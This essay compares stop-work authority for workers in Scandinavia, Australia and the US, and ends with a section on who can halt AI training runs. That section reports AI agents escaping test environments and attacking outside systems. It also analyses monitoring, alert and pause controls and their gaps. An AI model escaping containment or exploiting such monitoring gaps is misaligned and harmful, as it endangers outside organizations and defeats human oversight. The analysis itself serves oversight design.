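In Norway and Sweden, a worker can take the problem to a safety representative, who may halt the job for everyone. Section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act allows this when the representative considers employees' lives or health to be in immediate danger and nobody can avert the danger at once by other means. The representative may halt only as much work as seems necessary and must tell the employer immediately. Work stays halted until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether it may continue.

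Sweden's version has a name of its own, *skyddsombudsstopp*, or safety representative's stop. Swedish workplaces with at least five regular workers must have a representative, usually someone the local union appoints for three years. The stop works as follows:

1. The representative finds that a job poses an immediate and serious danger to a worker's life or health, and asks the employer to put it right.
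2. If the employer doesn't do so straight away, the representative orders the job to stop.
3. The stop lasts until the employer fixes the problem or the Swedish Work Environment Authority makes a decision.
4. An employer who disagrees with the stop can ask the authority to examine it. The authority then either prohibits the work or lifts the stop.
5. Either decision can go on appeal to an administrative court.

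A safety representative can stop work that endangers others, even if the representative's own job is safe. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* says this applies to both employees and hired workers, so a representative can protect agency staff who might hesitate to complain for themselves. The threshold is lower for solitary work, which the authority says a representative may stop even when the risk to health isn't imminent. A home-care worker visiting a threatening client might need this protection, since no colleague would be there to help.

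Representatives commonly record the stop on a form. The form in *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), from the paper workers' union Pappers, has spaces for the danger, what might happen if work continued, and possible remedies. The representative also records whether managers knew of the danger before the stop, and what they thought and why. An inspector who arrives later can therefore read both sides of the dispute from the time of the stop. The American offshore rule, by contrast, requires a record only of the decision to resume work.

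In both countries, a representative doesn't have to compensate the employer for losses that a stop causes, so the employer bears the cost of a false stop. Without this protection, a representative at a paper mill might risk more than a year's salary by halting a machine for an afternoon. Swedish employers also may not punish representatives for doing their job. A guide from Akavia (2025), a union for graduates, lists a right to damages in some cases and extra protection under the law on union representatives where the workplace has a collective agreement.

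Unlike the person with ultimate work authority on an American offshore platform, a Swedish employer can't overrule a stop on its own. This gives the employer a reason to fix the problem quickly and the representative a reason to call only stops that an inspector would uphold.

### How often Swedish representatives stop work

Arbetsmiljöverket publishes annual counts of the stops that employers ask it to examine:

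| Year | Stops referred to the authority | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

The 2025 total is the highest of the five years, and the increase is larger than it looks because 30 of the stops in 2021 concerned the coronavirus. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the stops in 2025, education for 19 and transport and storage for 12. The most common reasons were threats and violence and problems with the indoor environment. These industries and reasons suggest that the power is useful well beyond building sites and factories.

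Sweden had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, according to union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the government on recruiting more of them. So even in 2025, employers contested only about one stop for every 860 representatives. The total number of stops must be higher, because an employer who accepts a stop and fixes the problem has no reason to call the authority.

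The annual report doesn't give the number of stops the authority upheld, and that number would be hard to interpret. In many cases the authority gets the two sides to agree on a solution, so it never inspects the workplace or makes a decision. It decides others from documents and telephone calls. The stops that reach a formal ruling are probably the most disputed ones, so if the authority lifted half of them, that wouldn't mean half of all stops were false.

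The Swedish figures do help answer the company's argument in the Whirlpool case that Congress had wanted to keep workers from walking off the job to harass their employers. Swedish representatives have far more power than Deemer and Cornwell had, and they aren't liable for their mistakes. If they were using that power to pressure employers in ordinary disputes, employers would surely contest more than the hundred or so stops they contest nationwide each year.

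If an employer ignores a request for improvements, a representative can also ask the authority to rule on the matter while work continues. Representatives do this more often than they stop work. The authority received 469 such requests in 2025, more than four for every stop that an employer contested. A worker who isn't sure whether a danger is immediate therefore has an option between halting the job and doing nothing.

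Stops might still be rare because people are reluctant to use the power. The authority's 2024 report describes focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organizations. Participants from the unions in LO, the confederation that mainly represents manual workers, said that some people avoid becoming representatives because they fear falling out with their boss and colleagues, and that others have insecure jobs and think the role would mark them out as troublemakers. The power is no use in a workplace where nobody dares to become a representative. The organizations picked the participants, though, so the findings can't show how common these fears are.

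LO also thinks the grounds are too narrow. Its demands for reducing deaths at work include a wider right to stop work when life or health is at risk, wherever in the business the risk occurs (LO, 2024).

### Training before the power to halt in Australia

Australia's model safety law, which every state except Victoria has adopted in some form, gives a similar power to elected health and safety representatives. A representative may direct members of their work group to stop work if the representative has a reasonable concern that it would expose those workers to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The representative must first consult the employer and try to resolve the problem, unless the risk is too serious and urgent for that.

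An Australian representative can't give such a direction before completing approved training, normally a five-day course. Swedish and Norwegian laws entitle representatives to training but don't make the power to halt work depend on it. The Australian condition should reduce false stops, and a trained representative probably finds it easier to stand up to a manager. But newly elected representatives can't use the power until they finish the course, and an employer that is slow to arrange it makes them wait longer.

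The gap is less serious than it sounds because every worker, trained or not, may stop their own work on similar grounds. Australia requires training only for people who halt other people's work. Nuclear plants have a similar division, where anyone can stop their own work but only licensed operators handle the reactor's controls. The Australian training is far less demanding than an operator's license, which suits a power whose main drawback is lost time.

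### Whether the American protection works

An American worker whose employer retaliates for a refusal has 30 days to complain to OSHA under section 11(c), while nuclear workers have 180 days. The Code of Federal Regulations allows exceptions to the 30-day limit, such as when the employer has hidden or misrepresented its reason for firing the worker, but waiting for the result of a union grievance is not one of them. A worker subject to that limit who tries the company's own procedure first, and learns after six weeks that it has failed, will normally be too late to complain.

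OSHA is supposed to tell the worker within 90 days whether the employer broke the law, but under the regulation this is only a target. In 2020 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that retaliation investigations averaged 279 days across all the laws OSHA enforces. A worker without a job may find it hard to wait that long, which gives the employer an advantage in settlement talks.

If OSHA finds a violation of section 11(c) and the employer won't settle, only the Labor Department can sue, not the worker. A good case can therefore end because government lawyers have other priorities. Nuclear workers can eventually bring their own cases.

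Workers obtained a favourable outcome in only about 21 percent of the retaliation complaints that OSHA closed in the 2007 fiscal year, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Nearly all of these outcomes were settlements rather than formal findings in the worker's favour. The figure covers complaints under all the laws that OSHA then enforced, of which section 11(c) produced the most, and the office warned that OSHA's data contained errors.

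The pandemic strained the system further. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, studied about 1,700 complaints of COVID-19-related retaliation that OSHA had received by August 2020. OSHA had begun investigating about a fifth of them and had resolved about 2 percent. The low resolution rate makes the agency look worse than it should, since many of the cases were only weeks or months old. The low investigation rate is more worrying, because a complaint that OSHA never investigates has little chance of succeeding.

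As with nuclear workers' complaints, the low success rate doesn't mean that retaliation is rare. Suppose that employers punish 1,000 workers for refusing dangerous tasks, and that 100 of them complain. Another 100 workers complain without a good case. OSHA upholds 4 of the 200 complaints, 40 end in settlements, and the rest fail because they were late, the evidence was weak or the worker gave up. The agency has found merit in 2 percent of complaints, yet half of the people who complained were telling the truth, and employers punished 250 times as many workers as the agency vindicated. The same results could arise if employers had punished only 50 workers, all of whom complained, along with 150 people who had no case. (All of these numbers are invented.)

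The success rate alone can't distinguish between these situations. A survey of workers who had refused a task would be better evidence of how often employers retaliate, because it would include people who never complained. The rate does show that someone who complains to OSHA shouldn't count on winning. A worker deciding whether to refuse is likely to care more about the chance of winning than about how many employers break the law.

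### Danger to workers and danger to the public

Most of these laws protect people at work. The American regulation covers employees who would otherwise expose themselves to a workplace hazard, and section 502 concerns conditions "at the place of employment". Representatives in Norway and Sweden stop work to protect employees and other workers, and Australian representatives do so to protect members of their work group. The English text of Sweden's *Arbetsmiljölag (1977:1160)* (1977) gives the law's purpose as preventing "occupational illness and accidents" and ensuring a good work environment.

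Limiting the right to dangers that workers themselves face often makes no practical difference. If a tank of ammonia is about to burst, the people standing next to it are in at least as much danger as the town outside, so a refusal that protects them may also protect the town. The limit matters when a product endangers the public but not the workers who make it. For example, a food factory worker who discovers that a batch is contaminated is in danger only if she eats it. If she refuses to pack it, the American refusal rule doesn't protect her, although a law on reporting unsafe food might. If her colleagues join her, labour law may not protect them either, because they are not trying to improve their own working conditions.

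Some laws go further and cover danger to other people. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* describes the Seaman's Protection Act, which lets sailors refuse an order if they reasonably fear that obeying it would seriously injure them, other sailors or "the public". American truck drivers have a similar right to refuse to drive an unsafe vehicle. In Britain, a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat, and an employment appeal tribunal ruled in 1999 that the law's reference to "other persons" could include customers. Nuclear workers may refuse to take part in practices that nuclear law prohibits, whoever is at risk.

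Sailors and truck drivers can easily hurt strangers, so it is reasonable that they can legally refuse work that endangers the public. The same reasoning would apply to anyone whose mistakes mostly harm people outside their workplace, including staff at AI companies, but legislators have extended the right one industry at a time. In industries without this right, a worker who thinks a task endangers only the public usually has to rely on whistleblowing laws.

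## Why people who may stop work often carry on

In 2010 the RAD Group, a consulting firm in Texas, asked more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries what they did when they saw somebody working unsafely. Ninety-seven percent said their company's policy let them stop unsafe work, but respondents reported intervening in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. Surveys, interviews and fieldwork offer several explanations for this gap, and one study suggests that workers stop work more often than the usual counts indicate.

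### The survey behind a familiar figure

*Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011), the first published account of the RAD Group's survey, reported that employees saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 1.2. The survey's 39 percent is the share of unsafe acts in which workers intervened, not the share of workers who intervene. Safety+Health misread it when it reported that more than 60 percent of the workers said they would not speak up or intervene. If ten workers each saw ten unsafe acts and spoke up about four of them, they would intervene in 40 percent of the acts, but all of them would sometimes speak up. The magazine's version would be right only if about six of the ten never spoke up and the others always did.

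The explanation in Safety+Health also differs from the original one. Michael Allen, one of the survey's authors, told the magazine that workers feared retribution or some other punishment. In its 2011 press release, the RAD Group ruled out pressure from the company, supervisors or colleagues as the reason people kept quiet. About a quarter of respondents said they usually kept quiet because the other person would become defensive or angry, and about a fifth because it would make no difference. They had some grounds for both beliefs. By their own estimates, the other person became defensive in 27 percent of interventions and angry in 16 percent. The other person carried on regardless about a fifth of the time, and went back to the unsafe behaviour later more than half the time.

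The RAD Group ran the survey and presumably paid for it, since neither its articles nor its press release names an outside funder. The firm sells training and consulting, and it concluded that companies should train employees to intervene more skilfully. This is a reason to check how it got from the answers to that conclusion, though it doesn't make the answers false.

EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), which the firm's staff wrote, infers that people stay silent because they have tried to intervene before and it went badly. It points out that a quarter of respondents worry about a defensive reaction and that a quarter of interventions produce one. This inference looks weak. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of interventions, so the match doesn't show that the worried people were the ones who had met a defensive reaction. The two leading reasons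 also account for only about 44 percent of the answers. Neither article gives the others, which could include fear of managers.

A survey of current employees also misses anyone who has lost a job for speaking up. The first reader to comment on the article by Ragain and colleagues said this had happened to him. He said his bosses had dismissed his warning about a hazard, and the company laid him off after he truthfully answered an OSHA inspector's question about it. His account is unverified.

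Asked why other people act unsafely, 82 percent of the survey's respondents said it was usually because those people didn't want to make the extra effort. Only 8 percent gave that reason for their own unsafe acts, and 59 percent said they usually hadn't realized that what they were doing was unsafe. People probably judge their colleagues too harshly and themselves too leniently. If a worker approaches a colleague as though he were lazy, when he just hasn't noticed the danger, the colleague is likely to answer angrily.

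### What workers in the gas industry said

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, asked ten focus groups of people in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry what made it easier or harder to stop an unsafe task. They concluded that stopping depended partly on willingness, but also on procedures, technical conditions and the people nearby.

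Some workers feared how others would respond or doubted that others would find them credible. Other obstacles had little to do with courage: colleagues might disagree about how dangerous the work was, or a worker might be inexperienced or have an insecure job. Having to justify a stop also discouraged people.

Written policies helped because a worker could cite the policy as the reason for stopping, rather than their own judgement. Support from managers and the worker's own team helped too. Participants described several ways to stop, including transferring the job to someone else, so a stop doesn't have to involve a confrontation.

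Focus groups are good at uncovering these reasons, but they can't show how common each one is. Participants may also be reluctant to admit that they are afraid of their colleagues when those colleagues are present.

### Stops that nobody counts

Andrew Rae, who worked on the focus groups, also co-wrote *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), which describes three months of fieldwork at a water utility. A researcher rode in repair trucks with six crews, ten operators in all. Some were plumbers who worked alone on small leaks, and others worked in pairs, with an excavator, on larger pipes. The researcher also interviewed supervisors and safety staff.

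The crews often stopped work, leaving at least one job unfinished on more than half of the observed days. The plumbers who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They called the scheduling office and explained what the job needed, and the office sent another crew without anyone demanding a justification. New operators swapped advice about which jobs to hand back, since knowing this was part of being good at the work.

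The crews' reasons for stopping were mostly practical:

- another crew had better tools for the job
- the job needed more people
- it would run past the end of the shift
- it would cut off many customers' water at a busy time, such as dinner
- it was inside a rail corridor, and nobody had arranged the required railway observer

Several of these decisions also made the work safer, since a larger crew or better equipment can reduce the danger and a tired operator is more likely to make a mistake. But the operators saw them as decisions about how best to get the job done, not about safety, and sometimes the best way was to have someone else do it.

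Crews almost never stopped a job because of the company's safety checklists. They had to tick off safeguards before hazardous tasks, and five of the six crews said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. They did the job anyway, reasoning that the next crew would face the same item with the same tools. The exception was the job in the rail corridor, where the operator called his supervisor and asked for an observer without opening the checklist that required one. Stopping made sense to him because an observer could come and would make the job safer.

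This study gives reason to doubt any measure of stop-work authority that relies on counting formal stops. In an invented example, crews at one depot hand back 40 of 100 jobs in a week and file one stop-work report, while crews at another hand back none and file five reports. A manager who counts reports will conclude that the second depot's workers are readier to stop, though they stopped an eighth as many jobs. A low count may mean that workers are afraid, that the work is safe, or that people settle problems before anyone needs to file a form. Sweden's official count has a similar weakness because it covers only contested stops.

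Counting every handover would overstate how often crews stop because of danger. Havinga and colleagues included any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished at the planned time, even if the decision had nothing to do with danger. To get a useful figure, a company would have to ask what each interruption avoided.

The utility's crews also had an option that many workers lack, since another crew could usually take over. A drilling crew, for example, can't hand a half-finished well to a better-equipped crew. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, the utility's crews tended to carry on. They were also reluctant to leave once they had dug a hole, since they would have to fill it in or leave it open as a hazard to the public. Havinga and colleagues suggest that companies give workers more alternatives, such as specialist teams to take over difficult jobs. This seems more promising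 than putting up more posters about the authority to stop, at least for work that can wait.

### How common fear of retaliation is

Fear of punishment is easier to find in surveys about reporting hazards than in surveys about stopping work. In October 2025 Avetta, which sells software for managing contractors, surveyed 516 people in construction, manufacturing, mining and other high-risk American industries. Asked why they didn't report risks, 36 percent said reporting was a waste of time and 29 percent said they feared repercussions. Overall, 72 percent said they chose not to report risks. Avetta has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it is plausible that futility deters more people than fear does.

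WorkSafe New Zealand, a government regulator, got much more positive results. In its survey, 85 percent of workers agreed that they were comfortable having an honest conversation about health and safety with anyone at work, including their bosses, up five percentage points from 2023. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a conversation doesn't interrupt production, and a worker could be comfortable having one but still hesitate to halt a job.

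The National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018) describes a survey taken aboard the Deepwater Horizon shortly before the blowout. Only 46.3 percent of participants felt they could report an action of their own that had created a risk, such as dropping an object from a height, without fear of reprisal. One worker said he had seen people get fired because someone wrote a bad observation card about them, although the cards were part of a programme meant to improve safety. Admitting a mistake is different from stopping a job, but the two can overlap, since a worker who has just damaged a piece of equipment may be the only person who knows that the job should stop.

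Neither these surveys nor complaint statistics reliably show how many workers carry on with dangerous work because they fear retaliation. The survey results depend heavily on whether the question is about talking, reporting, admitting a mistake or stopping a job.

### Contractors, local habits and supervisors

In January 2018 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a two-day workshop in Houston for about 100 people on whether offshore workers could speak up about danger. A research programme funded by BP's payments after the Deepwater Horizon disaster paid for it. Rhona Flin, a psychologist who helped organize the workshop, wrote in Energy Voice that there seemed to be very little research on whether offshore workers felt confident enough to speak up. The speakers drew mostly on experience, and much of what they said would be hard to verify, but they described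 pressures that a survey can easily miss.

Having several employers on the same rig adds pressure to carry on. Contractors employ most of the people on drilling rigs, and Donald Holmstrom, who had recently retired from the CSB, complained that some safety regulations still didn't apply to contractors. The offshore stop-work rule does cover contractors' workers, but their employer may fear losing a customer if they interrupt the job, as on building sites. Flin listed the growing use of contractors among the barriers participants identified, and thought recent job losses in the industry were unlikely to make anyone bolder.

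Local habits matter too. In the National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018), Tom Macrae, a drilling supervisor with more than 30 years' experience worldwide, described workers in the Gulf of Mexico as "very compliant". He said that many had worked nowhere else and that they learned their practices from earlier generations of Gulf workers. He thought the old attitude that safety gets in the way had largely disappeared in Britain and Norway. Gulf workers also have little union representation. Unions represent workers at essentially none of the Gulf's offshore sites, compared with roughly 90 of America's 140 refineries.

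These regional comparisons can oversimplify. Steve Rae, who survived Piper Alpha and later became a senior manager, praised Britain's elected offshore safety representatives but said that taking the role might still be seen as a bad career move. Another participant, Mick Will, told the workshop that teams on the same platform could differ widely in how free they felt to speak. If he is right, a worker's immediate supervisor may matter more than the region or the company's policy.

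The National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018) summarizes a talk by David Walker, a safety manager at Halliburton, who urged managers to thank anyone who stops work, even when that person is wrong. He warned that one careless comment could destroy trust that would take months or years to rebuild. He had worked with four organizations that celebrated stops that cost them millions of dollars. Another speaker, Michael Fry, who runs a subsea equipment company, said that when a supervisor lets one person ignore a procedure, others will ignore it too.

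Fry also thought that workers often stopped and called the office because they lacked confidence, and that better technical training would let them solve more problems themselves. So a rise in stops can be a sign of inadequate training, even if each stop is sensible. A worker who doesn't understand the equipment is still right to call, and a manager who discouraged those calls before improving the training would make matters worse.

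### The bystander effect

People may be less likely to act on a danger when others can see it too. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, and it could matter a great deal for stop-work authority because everyone on a site has the same power to stop work. The two main explanations are that people may feel less responsible when somebody else could act, and that they may take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. People who are all privately worried can look calm and so reassure one another.

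The best-known evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in the late 1960s. An article from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, describes one in which 70 percent of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, compared with about 40 percent when others were present. Other researchers have found similar results many times.

The article applies these results to construction sites but offers no data from any site. Maldonado (2014), in *Recognizing inhibiting forces can help employees intervene in unsafe acts*, reports a talk in which Ron Ragain of the RAD Group made a similar argument about drilling rigs. He listed the bystander effect alongside production pressure, deference to authority and the urge to finish a task. His firm had surveyed people about why they kept quiet, but the survey didn't compare dangers seen by one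 person with those seen by several, so it couldn't test the bystander effect.

Fry's account of his first day offshore comes closest to a real example. After an incident, his supervisor asked why he had done nothing. He said everybody else was just standing around, so he had thought what they were doing was normal. This fits the theory well, but he was new and might not have recognized the danger on his own.

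At the water utility, plumbers who worked alone stopped more often than crews of two, but they also had more practical reasons to hand a job over. They often went out to diagnose vague complaints from the public, with fewer tools and no one to help. The difference should therefore not be attributed to the bystander effect.

Crew members also differ from the strangers in a laboratory because they know each other, have training, and often have a stated duty to intervene. Ragain himself said that people in a cohesive team are more likely to step forward. But a junior worker on a rig may be watching a boss, and the laboratory witnesses had no boss in the room. The effect may well occur at work, but the experiments don't show how strong it is there. A simple precaution is to name one person at each critical step to call a halt if needed, so that this person can't assume the decision belongs to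 someone else. Everyone else remains free to call a halt too.

### A simple model of the decision

Even a worker who notices the danger, understands it and feels responsible may have good personal reasons to carry on. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why.

Suppose a stop costs the firm an amount C, and a disaster would cost it L. Let p be the chance that carrying on leads to disaster, and assume that stopping would prevent it. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L, so the firm should stop when p × L is greater than C, or when

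p > C / L.

If a stop costs $200,000 and a disaster $10 billion, the firm should stop whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50,000. At that threshold, it should accept 49,999 false stops for every disaster it prevents.

Now suppose that a worker loses 1 unit from a false stop, through embarrassment, annoyed colleagues or a worse appraisal, and gains 4 units from a correct one. If carrying on brings the worker neither gain nor loss, stopping is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 × (1 − p). That gives

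p > 1 / (1 + 4) = 1/5.

The worker therefore stops only when the chance of disaster is above 20 percent, 10,000 times the firm's threshold. If a danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster, carrying on has an expected cost of $10 million, fifty times the cost of the stop, so the firm would want the worker to stop. But the worker expects to lose almost a full unit by stopping, and so stays quiet. This isn't cowardly or irrational, since the stop would look like a mistake 999 times out of 1,000.

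The gap depends on what the worker stands to gain or lose:

| Situation | Loss from a false stop | Gain from a correct stop | The worker stops when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| More praise for correct stops | 1 | 8 | 1 in 9 |
| Protection after false stops | 0.1 | 4 | 1 in 41 |
| Both | 0.1 | 8 | 1 in 81 |

Praising workers whose stops turn out to be right helps little when disasters are rare, because almost every stop will be false and workers will rarely earn the praise. For praise alone to bring a worker's threshold for stopping in line with the firm's, the reward for a correct stop would have to be nearly 50,000 times the penalty for a false one. Protecting workers from that penalty is more effective, because a false stop is the outcome they expect. But even cutting the penalty by nine-tenths leaves the worker far more reluctant to stop work than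 the firm should want.

This is the best argument for Walker's advice to thank people who are wrong. If thanks and full pay reduce the loss from a false stop to almost nothing, the worker's threshold for stopping falls almost to zero. But if false stops brought an actual reward, a worker would gain by stopping a perfectly safe job, so a company should aim to remove the loss from false stops without making them profitable.

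Reducing the cost of a stop can make both the firm and the worker willing to stop at a lower risk. If a stop cost the firm $20,000 instead of $200,000, the firm should want one at a chance of only 1 in 500,000. The worker doesn't pay for the stop, so the saving doesn't directly affect the worker's decision. But a short stop annoys fewer people and gives a manager less to complain about. If it cut the worker's loss from 1 to 0.1, the worker's threshold would fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 41. A mistaken pull on Toyota's andon cord delays work by seconds, and a handover at the water utility requires another crew to make a trip, which helps to explain why people in both places stop so readily.

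The model leaves out several things. A worker whose own life is in danger has far more than 4 units to gain, so the gap should be widest when the danger falls on other people. The firm may not bear the full loss either. If it expected to pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion, it would wait until the chance of disaster reached 1 in 5,000, which is too long for the people who would bear the other $9 billion. Nobody on a rig knows p, and a crew that has convinced itself a well is sound will carry on however well the company treats people who stop work unnecessarily.

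### Whether stop-work authority prevents accidents

None of the studies described here isolates an effect of stop-work authority on injury or disaster rates, because none compared accident rates at similar workplaces with and without it. Weber and colleagues asked what helps people to stop, Havinga and colleagues watched how they decide, and the RAD Group asked how often they intervene.

People in the industry are often more confident that stop-work authority improves safety. One expert told Safety+Health that many deaths and injuries "would go away" if workers stopped the job every time there was a problem. The IRMI article describes a construction manager who credited his company's improved safety record partly to its stop-work policy. He had no firm data and couldn't recall anyone ever stopping work. The policy might still have encouraged the conversations about safety that workers reported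 to him, but so might his other changes to the safety programme.

Chris Connor, who managed an offshore rig called the West Leo, told the National Academies workshop that the rig rose from 17th to first among the 19 in its division in about 14 months. He had urged workers at every meeting to stop unsafe jobs, and he recalled a junior worker stopping him and a company vice president because they weren't wearing gloves. But Connor had also enforced permits, improved planning and helped run a leadership course, and a rig ranked 17th had plenty of room to improve.

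Research on related measures gives little reason for confidence that stop-work authority improves safety. Airlines have long trained junior crew members to challenge their captains. Havinga and colleagues note that some of this training made people readier to speak up during exercises, but that researchers hadn't found that the wider programmes it belonged to improved safety. At the workshop, Rick Engler, a member of the CSB, mentioned a correlation between safety and the use of safety committees in some American states, but said the data were very limited. Safety committees do much more than stop work, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether stopping work helps.

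A good study would be difficult to run because 97 percent of employees say they already have the authority, which leaves few workplaces for comparison. The federal offshore rule didn't create a comparison group either, since it applied to every operator by the same deadline. A company could randomly choose some sites to introduce better protection for workers who make false stops a year before the others, then compare injuries between the two groups. It would have to watch for changes in reporting, because workers who feel safer about stopping may also report injuries they would once have hidden.

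Fewer injuries wouldn't necessarily mean fewer disasters. On the day of the blowout, people aboard the Deepwater Horizon were celebrating a record low injury rate. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't keep gas in a well. Disasters are also too rare for most studies to measure directly. Suppose a platform has an average of one disaster in 1,000 years of operation, and stop-work authority halves that rate. If a study followed 1,000 platforms with the authority and 1,000 without it for ten years, there would on average be five disasters in the first group and ten in the second, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

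## Who can halt a training run or a release at AI companies

At AI companies, the power to halt work belongs mostly to executives, committees and the teams that respond to alerts. At OpenAI, senior leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Since August 2026, the company has also expected its response teams to pause work if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. Hanford lets every employee stop other people's work, but no frontier developer appears to do so.

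OpenAI introduced most of these rules after AI agents (models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks) escaped test environments at several companies and attacked outside organizations' computers.

### Advice and decisions at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last revised substantially in April 2025, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

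OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, so a Critical finding can interrupt a training run.

The advisory group can't halt a training run or a release. It can only make recommendations to management. Most employees at a Californian oil refinery can also only recommend a shutdown, but their recommendations go to an operator who can act without permission.

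In October 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, the company agreed that the board committee could require safeguards up to and including halting a release. The committee could do this against the executives' wishes, but only if somebody told its members about the problem in time.

Other employees can raise concerns through internal whistleblowing, under a company policy that prohibits retaliation, but managers may continue the work while they consider the concern. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes two employees who emailed top executives months before the incidents, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could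 be released on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. Both employees were anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages.

Those two employees at OpenAI could only try to persuade people who were worried about a release date, whereas at Hanford they could have stopped the tests, and the executives would have needed their agreement to resume. Employees also told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions.

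### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

The August rule gives some power to halt work to people below the top of the company. It applies mainly to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score that reinforces whatever it did to succeed. The model may run code or use other tools during this training, so it can cause harm long before anyone releases it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the process works like this:

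1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it generates a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If something looks suspicious, automated investigators examine what the model has done and whatever reasoning they can see.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's raising a concern.
4. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it gives the alert the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
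5. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Unresolved doubt is enough to require a pause, whereas Morton Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. A nuclear plant's technical specifications similarly require a shutdown when a repair takes too long.

Suppose the system sends 50 highest-priority alerts in a month, two of them real, and teams pause any activity whose alert they can't clear in time. If they clear 40 of the 48 false alerts, they pause ten activities, eight of them unnecessarily. With better investigative tools that let them clear 46, they would make only two unnecessary pauses while still catching both real problems. If the teams needed proof of danger before pausing, they could avoid all the false stops, but both real problems might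 continue while they looked for evidence.

A pause is easier to reverse than many industrial stops because the company has saved copies of the model's weights. The main drawbacks are delay and idle chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The rule relies on people to act, and OpenAI has not explained what happens if they let the activity continue. The research team may want its own run to go on, but the published rule doesn't specify who decides if the three teams disagree, or who may restart the work. Even if everyone meets the targets, an agent that can act in seconds could keep running for up to an hour between the first concern and the pause.

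The requirement covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a newer model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Leadership still decides on releases, which the requirement doesn't cover.

### Dissent reports and vetoes

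The 30-minute rule applies only after an alert, so it can't stop people from starting a badly planned run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the company couldn't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

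卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the recommended approval process:

1. The training team prepares a safety case covering how it will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
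4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them may veto the run.
5. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company immediately activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report addresses the weakness at Davis-Besse, where the quality staff made the same mistake as everyone else. Someone assigned to find flaws is more likely to question a shared assumption, and has a legitimate reason to do so even if it annoys colleagues. But the person who writes the report cannot veto the run. If the training team gives a poor answer and all the senior reviewers accept it, the run goes ahead.

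Giving each reviewer a veto is stronger than a majority vote, because the head of safety can block a run that everyone else supports. The vetoes help less if all the reviewers rely on the same faulty safety case. Reviewers also have different incentives. The head of research may have promised results by a certain date, so OpenAI recommends making the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case and any incident response, and including both in their performance appraisals. That should make them more careful, though they may still see the drawbacks of a delay every week and almost never see the benefit of avoiding an accident.

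Senior people hold all the named vetoes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi favors extending them to the board and to members of the technical staff.

The September guidelines also recommend an automatic pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a system that alerts an on-call person and can pause the affected run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run stops, as an assembly line does when nobody responds to a pull of the andon cord.

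But acknowledging an alert doesn't resolve it. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and an engineer acknowledges it at 2.05 but does nothing more, the automatic pause no longer applies, and any pause depends on the 30-minute rule and on colleagues willing to enforce it. A tired engineer could dismiss alerts the way some group leaders at NUMMI dismissed cord pulls.

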